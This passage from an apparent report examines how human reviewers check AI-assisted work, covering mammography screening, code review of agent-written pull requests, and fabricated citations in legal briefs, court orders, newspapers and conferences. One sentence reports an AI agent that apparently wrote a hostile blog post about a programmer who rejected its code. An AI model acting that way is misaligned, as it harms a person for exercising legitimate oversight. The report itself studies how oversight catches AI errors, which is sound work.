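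People miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have found it in laboratory searches, in baggage screening and in the reading of mammograms, where only 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. Boredom may contribute, but the effect would appear even in a reader whose attention never slipped. A suspicious-looking item is less likely to contain an error when errors are rare, so a sensible reader wants stronger evidence before flagging it:

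odds of an error after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the item would be to look as it does if it contained an error than if it were sound. The reader in the earlier examples misses 20% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work when one item in ten contains an error. If how suspicious items look follows a bell curve, with the same spread for sound and faulty work but a higher average for faulty work, this reader flags anything with at least a 23% chance of containing an error. The table shows what happens if the reader keeps that 23% threshold and stays just as attentive while errors become more or less common.

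| Items that contain an error | Strength of evidence needed to flag | Errors missed | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 4% | 22% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 30 | 55% | 0.5% |

The reader's ability to tell good work from bad is the same in every row.

The mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows a shift of this sort in radiologists. Half of the women in the study had cancer, but radiologists had originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The original radiologists recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer and 6 of the 379 healthy women. Working without AI, the study's radiologists recalled 307 of the women with cancer and 124 of the healthy women. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that it was common and began to recall women more readily.

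The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because different radiologists did the two sets of readings, and a mistaken flag in the study would not bring a woman back for tests. Better information does not explain the extra cancers found in the study, though, since the original radiologists could see biopsy histories and reported symptoms and the study's radiologists could not.

With the AI, the radiologists caught fewer cancers but cleared more healthy women. The manufacturer's software had a threshold suited to ordinary screening, in which few women have cancer, and seeing its results made the radiologists flag fewer cases. The average time for two readings also fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Practice may explain some of this drop, because the round with AI always came second.

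The experiments described here do not directly show whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Cymek's pairs found 71% of rare targets where people working alone found 40%, so a second reader helps when targets are rare. But targets were equally rare throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the miss rate rises less for pairs than for individuals as targets become rarer. There is reason to doubt that it does, because both readers face the same low rate and both will want stronger evidence before reporting an error. In the example above, two readers who miss errors independently would together miss 4% of them when one item in ten is faulty, and 30% when one in a hundred is.

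### What a better AI does to the second reader

Suppose an organisation adopts a better AI, and the share of items that reach the second reader with an error falls from 10% to 1%. Of every 10,000 items, 100 now contain an error, down from 1,000. By the figures in the table, the second reader lets 55 errors through, down from 200. The organisation's work is much better, but the second reader still reads all 10,000 items and now catches 45 errors instead of 800.

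The reader could keep catching 80% of errors by flagging as readily as before. About six out of seven flags would then be wrong, and colleagues who have to answer them would soon lose patience.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the remaining errors are as easy to see as the old ones. A better AI is likely to remove many of the easy errors first. It also builds up the kind of record that led second checkers to relax in the 2022 experiments and in the study of document checking. Similarly, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect that if an AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists will flag less and miss more on the low-risk list, though they did not test this. The German radiologists described at the start of the report did spend only about half as long on examinations that their software had tagged "normal".

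### Feedback when errors are rare

Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy for loafing, but it requires a record of who missed what, and that record builds slowly when errors are rare. If 1% of items contain an error, a reader who checks 1,000 items will see about ten errors. A good reader who catches 80% of errors will find six or fewer of the ten about one time in eight. A weaker reader who catches 60% will find eight or more about one time in six. A manager who compared the two on this evidence could rate the weaker reader higher.

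In practice the record would be even sparser, because many missed errors are never discovered. Airports address this by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of luggage, which gives screeners more to find and lets managers measure how many they catch. Planting errors in AI-assisted work can test its reviewers in the same way. Cymek also suggests training people on sets where targets are common, in the hope that they will remain more likely to spot targets when these become rare again.

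An easier step is to record each reader's verdict separately instead of a single joint approval, so that both readers know anyone can trace an error found later back to them. The feedback should cover false alarms as well as misses. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their work, raised 3.8 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. That difference could be due to chance, but a reader judged only on misses has a strong incentive to flag too much.

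## Code review when AI writes the code

Feedback, planted errors and careful second readings all take reviewers' time, and AI is making that time scarcer in software. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and submits changes by itself, can now produce more pull requests in a day at a programmer's request than a colleague can read. Yet many teams still want a second person to approve every change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026), a history of the practice, cites a study from before the AI boom in which 75% of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, required this approval.

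If the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers, a team with such a rule can let changes wait longer, read each one less closely, or let some through unread, and one company did all three.

### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged (added to the program) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, and the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

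The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over that period, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all changes without comment.

The amount of code that goes unread has increased by more than the percentages alone suggest, because the volume of code has also grown. The table applies the rounded shares to that growth, starting from 100 changes in early 2025.

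| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number without any human review grew about ninefold.

A fixed amount of attention spread over more code is enough to explain this pattern, even if reviewers were as conscientious as before. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the target, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers for 3.1 times as many changes, so if every reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of reviews a month, the commented share would have fallen from 39% to about 19%. It actually fell to 21%. Social loafing may also have played a part.

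Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of changes that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved work. That time peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. The loss of human review therefore affected the company's code as a whole, including code that people still wrote themselves.

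### Why reverts did not rise

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes while human review decreased. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the codebase.

Perhaps the lost reviews had caught little. Even before the target, people had approved half of all changes without comment, and they may have barely read some of them. Automated review now covered most changes and may have caught much of what people no longer looked for.

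But reverts and quick fixes reveal only errors that somebody notices soon and traces to their source, and most of the problems reviewers find don't surface that way. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a classification of review findings in which 77% concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, and 23% concerned whether it worked correctly. Nobody reverts a change because it duplicates an existing function or has a misleading comment, but such problems make the code harder to alter months later.

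Even if some of the lost reviews would have prevented serious bugs, the effect could be hard to see. The company lost commented reviews on 18 of every 100 changes. If one in 50 of those reviews would have prevented a revert by catching a bug, losing them would add fewer than four reverts per 1,000 changes. A shift in the type of work could easily hide an increase that small.

Other figures in the study give some reason for concern. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, while their changes overall grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues had no records linking each fix to its cause, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. The study also reports that AI-labelled changes were less likely to be reverts, but this measures how often AI was used to write reverts and doesn't show how often AI-written code had to be reverted.

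Research is divided on whether AI-assisted coding causes damage that takes longer to appear. He and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which open-source projects that adopted an AI coding tool had a lasting increase in code complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code written with AI help no harder to extend. The company's record is good evidence against a sudden wave of visible failures, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that from it. It is weak evidence about maintainability, where human review would be expected to help most.

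### Two samples from GitHub

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for popular GitHub projects, and found that 61% had no recorded review. But where the data also contained human-written pull requests, projects reviewed agents' work slightly more often than people's, at 71% compared with 65%.

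The two results differ because they cover different projects. The larger sample includes every popular project in the data with at least one agent-written pull request. The smaller one keeps only projects that also have human-written pull requests, so that both kinds of change face the same maintainers and customs. Subtracting the smaller sample from the larger leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, of which 74% had no recorded review. Some of these may come from projects where one person directs an agent and has no colleague to ask for a review, but the data set includes only a sample of human-written changes, which isn't enough to confirm this. The 61% figure thus reflects both which projects use agents and how people treat agents' code.

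| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI agents reviewed | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI agents reviewed | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Only people reviewed | 4% | 6% | 17% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones. But among the changes that had any review, people were the only reviewers of 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. Instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, made up 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes and 2% of their comments on human-written ones. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or may only be passing on a warning from an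 automated test.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because the data do not show whether someone approved it silently or nobody reviewed it. This choice could greatly affect the results. At the company He and colleagues studied, people silently approved about half of all changes, and the same rule would have classed many of those as unreviewed.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. The data set that Duma and colleagues used was first described in July 2025, so it may reflect the earlier period, when people were experimenting with agents and checking little. However, Agarwal and colleagues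 also cite a study that followed individual reviewers of agents' code and found that they approved more and commented less over time. A project can therefore start requiring human review of every change while each reviewer gradually looks less closely.

### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes, and 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

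| Share of respondents who | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if they cannot resolve a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

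Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written code, but fewer accepted passing tests as sufficient reason to approve it. Another common-mode failure can occur when an agent misunderstands a requirement and builds the same mistake into both the program and its tests, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong.

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented limits or earlier design decisions. Another 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong, and 27% mentioned the size or number of changes. These answers overlap with the reasons practitioners gave in the 3,100 blog posts and online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues sampled. One writer described colleagues with 200 AI-written changes to review as "skimming, not reading".

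Reasoning through the critical cases is also the check that takes the most attention. Respondents were asking more of themselves just as, in the company's data, each reviewer had twice as many changes to review. That may explain why reviewers say they would block a doubtful change, yet the profession approves so many without comment. Many respondents also came from open-source projects, where a maintainer can reject a stranger's contribution, while the company's reviewers were judging colleagues who had a target to meet.

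Experiments provide weaker evidence that reviewers treat AI-written code differently. In one that Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In a smaller laboratory study, 28 students who knew that code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking. Reviewers who say they distrust AI-written code may therefore do some extra checking without reliably making better decisions, and the code's complexity may matter more than its label.

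### Starting from an AI's review

Many reviewers now see an AI's comments on a pull request before they start their own review. Tufano and colleagues tested how such comments affect which problems reviewers find. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. Developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT using GPT-4, or a prepared review that listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI had written.

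| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review (median) | Problems of all kinds reported (average) | Different lines that all reviewers together commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

Developers who worked unaided found half of the planted problems, and those who started from ChatGPT's review found no more. ChatGPT had already pointed out 42% of the problems on average, so if the developers kept all of those, they caught only about one in seven of the problems it had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, and the problems that ChatGPT missed may have been harder than the rest, but it is far below the share that developers found unaided.

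The additional problems in their reports were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other problems that ChatGPT raised. One of the serious errors ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

The last column of the table matters most for a second reader. Each developer commented on about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but with an AI review, different developers commented on the same lines more often. Two people who start from the same AI review are therefore likely to overlook the same places. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

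GPT-4 with a one-line prompt is a weak reviewer by today's standards, and a better one would leave fewer problems for people to find. The complete review gives some idea of what working with a better reviewer would be like. Developers kept almost all of its comments but saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Every comment about a planted problem was correct, so the experiment could not show whether developers would have caught an incorrect one.

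Developers may not welcome the suggested order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish firm WirelessCar, found that developers generally preferred an AI review that appeared at the start to one they could request. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. An early AI review helps developers understand unfamiliar code, but those who don't know the code are also the least able to notice what the AI has missed.

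Existing comments do not always narrow a reviewer's attention, however. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review code containing two kinds of bug. Some saw an earlier reviewer's comment about one kind. The researchers expected these developers to find more bugs of that kind and fewer of the other. For three of the four bugs tested, the comment made no difference. The exception was a failure to check whether a function has received an empty value, which reviewers seldom think of. Developers who had seen a comment about one such bug were much more likely to find another, and were no worse at finding the other kind.

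The two experiments are compatible. A single comment reminds a reviewer to look for a type of problem and leaves the rest of the code still to be reviewed. A full list of comments can look like a finished review, so the reviewer checks the list instead of the code. Neither experiment tested what happens when the earlier reviewer, whether a person or an AI, has found nothing wrong, which is the usual situation with an AI-reinforced error.

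Researchers have done less direct testing of AI-written descriptions of code changes than of AI-written reviews. Duma and colleagues cite a study of agents' pull requests, which found that requests were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge when their descriptions did not match the code. Some reviewers evidently notice a mismatch, but such data cannot show how often a fluent description keeps reviewers from noticing one.

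An ordinary review may reasonably be expected to find half of the planted problems under good conditions like these, where the programs had at most 528 lines and the developers had no stated time limit. Reviewers can do better with more structure. Kamalı and colleagues recount that Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in 1976, with trained moderators, individual preparation and group meetings, and reported that they could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Software teams later gave up most of that structure because it was slow. The number of problems reviewers catch therefore depends heavily on how much time an organisation is willing to give them, and AI has multiplied the amount of code they would need to review.

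Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce what people contribute. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of developers in industry, found that the number of human comments per pull request did not fall significantly after an automated reviewer was introduced. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on a smaller share of changes. The contrast suggests that this was due more to the growing volume of changes than to an AI having already commented, but the two workplaces differ in too many ways to be sure.

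### Rules for AI-written changes

Open-source projects have begun to write rules to protect their reviewers' time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey of 239 practitioners, summarises research on these policies. Among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, ranked by stars, 118 had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some other projects refuse all AI-generated code.

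Evidence on whether such rules work is thin. One study in that summary linked adopting an AI policy to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, but projects that write policies may already be better organised, so the policy may not be the cause. A separate study of 294 projects found that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than expected without the pressure of AI contributions. Projects that defend themselves against careless submissions may also be turning away newcomers who did careful work.

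Companies can instead relax the second-reader rule. Late in the study period, the company that He and colleagues followed began to let some changes through with an AI's review and automatic approval. Waiting times for changes as a whole then improved, but those for changes with a written human comment did not return to their old level. The overall improvement came mainly from sending fewer changes to human reviewers. Whether that was wise depends on which changes the company exempted, which the later section on designing a review workflow discusses.

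A stricter approach is to require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues would ban AI from writing code for security, authentication or core data structures, and would have a lead engineer review all code in those areas. A senior reviewer probably knows more of the undocumented limits that worried the survey's respondents. None of these studies measured the effect of senior approval, but the company's figures show how much reviewing would be needed if the rule covered every AI-assisted change.

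In the study's breakdown by rank, about one in five of the company's non-managerial engineers held one of the two most senior ranks. If each engineer submitted 44 changes a month, 90% of these were AI-written, and every AI-written change needed senior approval, each engineer in those two ranks would have to approve about 190 a month, or nine every working day. The median reviewer there wrote comments in about three reviews a month. Such a rule would probably lead senior engineers to approve many changes without comment, and leave the company's most knowledgeable people little time for other work. Limiting the rule to a small set of dangerous changes avoids most of these problems, although someone still has to recognise which changes are dangerous.

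### When the submitter has not read the code

A second-reader rule depends on someone having already read the work. A programmer who writes a change by hand has to think about each line, which is an imperfect but real check. If the programmer instead asks an agent for the change and submits the result unread, the colleague who reviews it is the first reader, and there is no second reader even though two names appear on the pull request.

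Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had called on the agent. For 21.5% of human-written pull requests, only the author examined the change. Agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who called on the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

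The number of people who have read and understood the code matters more for catching errors than whether they are called authors or reviewers. An AI-written change that only the agent's user has examined has had at most one human reading, while a human-written change that a colleague has examined has had two, counting the author's. If the submitter does not read an AI-written change and a colleague approves it at a glance, nearly all of its errors get through unless an automated check stops them.

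A submitter who has not read the code can still check how the program behaves. Someone who knows the customers well may run it, try unusual inputs and notice that it calculates a refund wrongly. This first check may complement a colleague's reading of the code, much as the accountant and the librarian complemented each other in the earlier example. But it will not reveal an exposed password or a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the program at once. The colleague needs to know which kind of check the submitter made, because otherwise each may assume the other has covered the rest.

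Reviewers seem to be aware that the person behind an AI-written change may not understand it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 71% said they ask the author to clarify complicated logic in human-written changes, but only 50% said they ask the person behind an AI-written one. About a third wanted that person to state that they could explain and maintain the change, twice as many as for human-written code. Naming someone to maintain the code was no more popular for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Respondents apparently wanted evidence of understanding, which naming a maintainer does not provide.

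People can easily sign a statement without that understanding, as the double signatures on hospital medicines show. The lack of understanding can also build up. Practitioners in the sample that Agarwal and colleagues analysed argue that reviewers learn how a program works by reading changes to it, so a team that skims today's changes will be less able to judge next year's. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, and ten months of stable revert rates would not rule it out.

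A more demanding test is to ask the submitter to explain, without the AI's help, how the change handles one or two cases where a mistake would be serious. This takes a few minutes, and a submitter who expects the question has a reason to read the code first. If they cannot answer, the team should count the colleague's review as the first reading and find another reader if the change is risky enough to need two.

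## What editors, peer reviewers and courts miss

A colleague who reviews a program can read the whole program, but editors, peer reviewers and judges often read a text about something that is not in front of them, such as an interview, a court ruling or an earlier study. They can read every sentence carefully and still miss an invented quotation, because the mistake shows only when someone compares the quotation with the source.

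### Reading for sense and checking sources

An editor mainly checks that a text makes sense, while a cite-checker opens each source. Good writing used to be some evidence of good research, since a lawyer who quoted a ruling aptly had usually looked at it. A language model can produce an apt quotation without consulting any ruling, so good writing is now weaker evidence of good research.

An April 2025 legal brief contains several kinds of error that readers can find only by checking the sources. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm and wanted internal documents that the company was withholding as privileged because they involved legal advice. A filing at the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) contains the brief, sworn statements by three of her lawyers, and an order penalising their firms. About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief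 were wrong in some way.

| Question for the checker | How to answer it | A failure in the Lacey brief |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search a legal database | *Booth v. Allstate*, a ruling that the lawyers later could not find |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the text of the source | *Aetna v. Superior Court*, a real ruling with an invented sentence |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant passage | *National Steel v. Superior Court*, a real ruling that the lawyers later cited for a more general point |

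Legal expertise gave little protection, because much of the invented material stated the law correctly. The lawyers noted that other courts had made the ruling the brief attributed to *Booth*. An expert checking only whether the brief stated the law correctly would have accepted that ruling and kept reading.

The firms argued that the brief's account of the law was nearly correct. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the document dispute, called this "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". The invented *National Steel* quotation appeared to support Lacey's position strongly, and Wilner wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order.

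### A brief from two law firms

The errors began with Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, who was preparing for a trial due to start on the day the brief was filed. He used three AI research tools to help make an outline with case citations and emailed it to two lawyers at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, wrote the draft, verifying the cases from Vahedy's own research but assuming that those in the outline were "already cite checked".

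Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, read the draft and commented on its argument and examples. He "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland, whose firm took responsibility for the final version, also assumed that they had been checked. Vahedy relied on a check before the drafting and Keech on one after it, but neither check happened.

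Vahedy and Keech trusted the outline because they knew and respected Copeland. The nurses and laboratory inspectors described earlier also checked less when they had reason to rely on a colleague, but here Copeland had not done the work his reputation implied.

K&L Gates also blocked staff from using AI tools such as the one Copeland had used until they had completed training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. This rule applied only to the firm's own lawyers, so it had no effect on AI-generated research that another firm emailed to them.

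Wilner looked up the rulings because the brief had made him curious about them. When he could not verify two, he wrote to the lawyers, who corrected those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Keech later explained that he had been confident the problem was limited to those two. But one invented citation is strong evidence that nobody checked the others from the same outline, so the lawyers should have checked all 27 citations.

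That check came only after Wilner demanded an explanation. Each of the three lawyers then checked every citation, and they finished within four days of the original filing. Copeland and Keech listed the same ten citations for correction, but the lawyers had compared notes. Finding the errors took no unusual skill once someone opened the sources. Wilner threw out the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

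### Texts that skipped a check

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders with errors from their staff's use of AI. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Judge Henry Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people who had no involvement. Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned both judges, wrote that Judge Julien Neals's opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that were not in the cited sources.

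Judges Wingate and Neals normally have several people review a draft, and their clerks verify the results of cite-checking software. Wingate (2025) told the US courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity, and that an early draft went onto the public record without this review. Neals (2025) gave a similar account of a student intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. If both accounts are right, the drafts never went through the judges' usual review, so the errors do not show that it is weak.

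However, these accounts come from the judges themselves, and their two letters, written a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word. Neither judge explained who posted the draft or whether he had read it first. In both cases, lawyers for the defendants pointed out the errors. Neals's opinion had stood for three weeks by then.

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that it had bought from King Features, a content distributor. The supplement included a reading list by a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, who had used AI for his research without checking the results. More than half of the books did not exist (Fortune, 2025), and the invented titles were attributed to real authors. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a vice president of the newspaper's owner said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement.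 Willison (2025) quotes his explanation that the paper had not historically reviewed such inserts, "mainly because it's coming from a newspaper publisher".

The Sun-Times treated a reputable supplier as evidence that someone had already checked the work, the same reasoning that misled the lawyers at K&L Gates. Buscaglia said in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* that the paper trusted the content it bought to be accurate. Searching for a few of the titles would have exposed the problem, and an editor who knew the authors might have noticed it without a search.

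A knowledgeable editor would have had more trouble spotting the false quotation in an article that the technology site Ars Technica published on 13 February 2026. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who rejected an AI agent's code and then became the subject of a hostile blog post that the agent had apparently written. It attributed to Shambaugh's own blog the warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The remark suits the subject, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* confirmed that it does not appear in the blog.

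The article had two bylines. One of the reporters, Benj Edwards, took responsibility and said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of its actual words. Ars Technica already had a written policy on AI. The blog was public, so anyone could have searched it for the quoted words in a minute. Shambaugh, whom the site had not interviewed, noticed the error, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. The site withdrew the article and dismissed Edwards.

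Except in the case of the reading list, the people who caught these errors either knew the facts firsthand or looked up the source, so a newsroom can catch invented quotations by sending each one to the person quoted before publication. But the known cases are those in which someone was able to object. An invented remark attributed to a dead author, or a false reference to an obscure report, harms nobody who is likely to read it, so such errors probably take longer to come to light than the known cases suggest.

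### How often invented references get through

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because software can look up millions of references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles never match because a database is incomplete or the software misreads the reference. The share of unmatched titles was roughly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, which the paper attributes to AI. Counting only the increase excludes ordinary errors, as long as these did not become more common too.

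By August 2025, the increase in invented references had reached 0.27% of references in a large sample of peer-reviewed biomedical articles and 1.91% in a collection of social-science preprints (papers that authors post before journal review). Across the four collections in the study, the trend implied about 147,000 invented references for the whole of 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few among many genuine ones, so a reader who checks only some of them will often find nothing wrong.

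The most direct evidence on editors and peer reviewers comes from 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references. Zhao and colleagues compared them with the versions that journals later published and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained, so journal review and revision had removed only about 15%. Peer review may stop a larger share than this, because the comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected. It may also catch less, because authors may have deleted some of the references for unrelated reasons while revising.

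Invented references have also appeared at selective AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned most of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 confirmed cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), including their workshops.

| Conference papers | Papers examined | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
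|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 51 | 1.1% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The NeurIPS figure varies slightly, and Fortune (2026) gives at least 53 papers. The two audits used different methods, so their shares are not directly comparable, and both probably missed some cases. The rise between 2024 and 2025 is more reliable, since Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar rise, though with much smaller numbers, at the SIGCSE computing education conference, from three invented references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

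At least three reviewers had read each NeurIPS paper and could have searched for any entry in its reference list. The conference had told them to flag hallucinations, according to a board statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). But Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers are likely to notice an invented reference only if they know the cited work well, and that they have little time to look up the rest.

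Three conscientious reviewers can easily miss an invented reference. The median paper in the audit by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references. If one is invented and each reviewer looks up five at random, there is only a 34% chance that any of them will check it. If they divided the list and looked up 13 each, they would cover all of it. Independent readings help when a reader may overlook something in plain view, but looking up references works better when each person takes a different part of the list.

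A quick search can also mislead. Sakai and colleagues found a paper listed in Google Scholar that its supposed authors had never published, and other papers had already cited it. An author can therefore copy an invented reference without using AI, and a reviewer who looks it up there may conclude that it is real. Opening the paper itself on the publisher's or conference's site is a safer check.

### Errors that a reader can see without the sources

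Few reviewers try to look up every reference, so invented references are a poor test of how well they read. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested reading directly in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three manuscripts, each with nine major and five minor planted mistakes. The mistakes concerned how the research was done, and a reviewer could find them without looking anything up.

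Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first manuscript. Some then received training, but it made little difference. The averages for the later manuscripts were 2.7 and 3.0. If every error had been equally hard to find and reviewers had missed errors independently, two reviewers would have caught about 49% of the major errors in the first manuscript between them, and three about 64%. The true figures were probably lower, because some errors were much easier to spot than others.

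These numbers count the errors reviewers reported, which may be fewer than they noticed. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can already recommend rejection and has little reason to list a third. Even so, editors expect too much of peer review if they assume it finds most serious errors. The experiment also predates AI-written manuscripts, whose fluent prose may make such errors harder to notice, as it did for the office workers who reviewed an AI-polished proposal.

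Two readers do much better at screening abstracts for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question. Screeners read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies might qualify. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) had 280 people make almost 25,000 decisions about 2,000 abstracts online, then compared those decisions with the ones made in two published reviews.

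| | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant studies kept |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 13.4% | 20.8% |
| Two screeners | 2.5% | 31.3% |

If the two screeners' misses had been fully independent, pairs would have missed 1.8% of relevant studies, which is close to what they did miss. The second screener missed only about 19% of what the first had missed, compared with 60% or more in some of the mammography studies. Much of the difference is probably due to the task. Screeners have written criteria and a short text that usually contains the facts they need, so many of their misses are likely to be slips, which a second person rarely repeats. However, pairs also kept about 50% more irrelevant studies than single screeners did, and someone has to read those in full.

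Many review teams would like an AI to replace one of the two people. In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, and three similar organisations set conditions for using AI. The review team remains responsible for the review, must be able to show that the AI does not compromise its rigour, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. To show that the review is still rigorous, a team could test the AI on abstracts that people have already screened. It should count how many of the studies missed by one person were also missed by the AI, because an AI that is accurate overall may still miss the same studies.

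### Automatic reference checks

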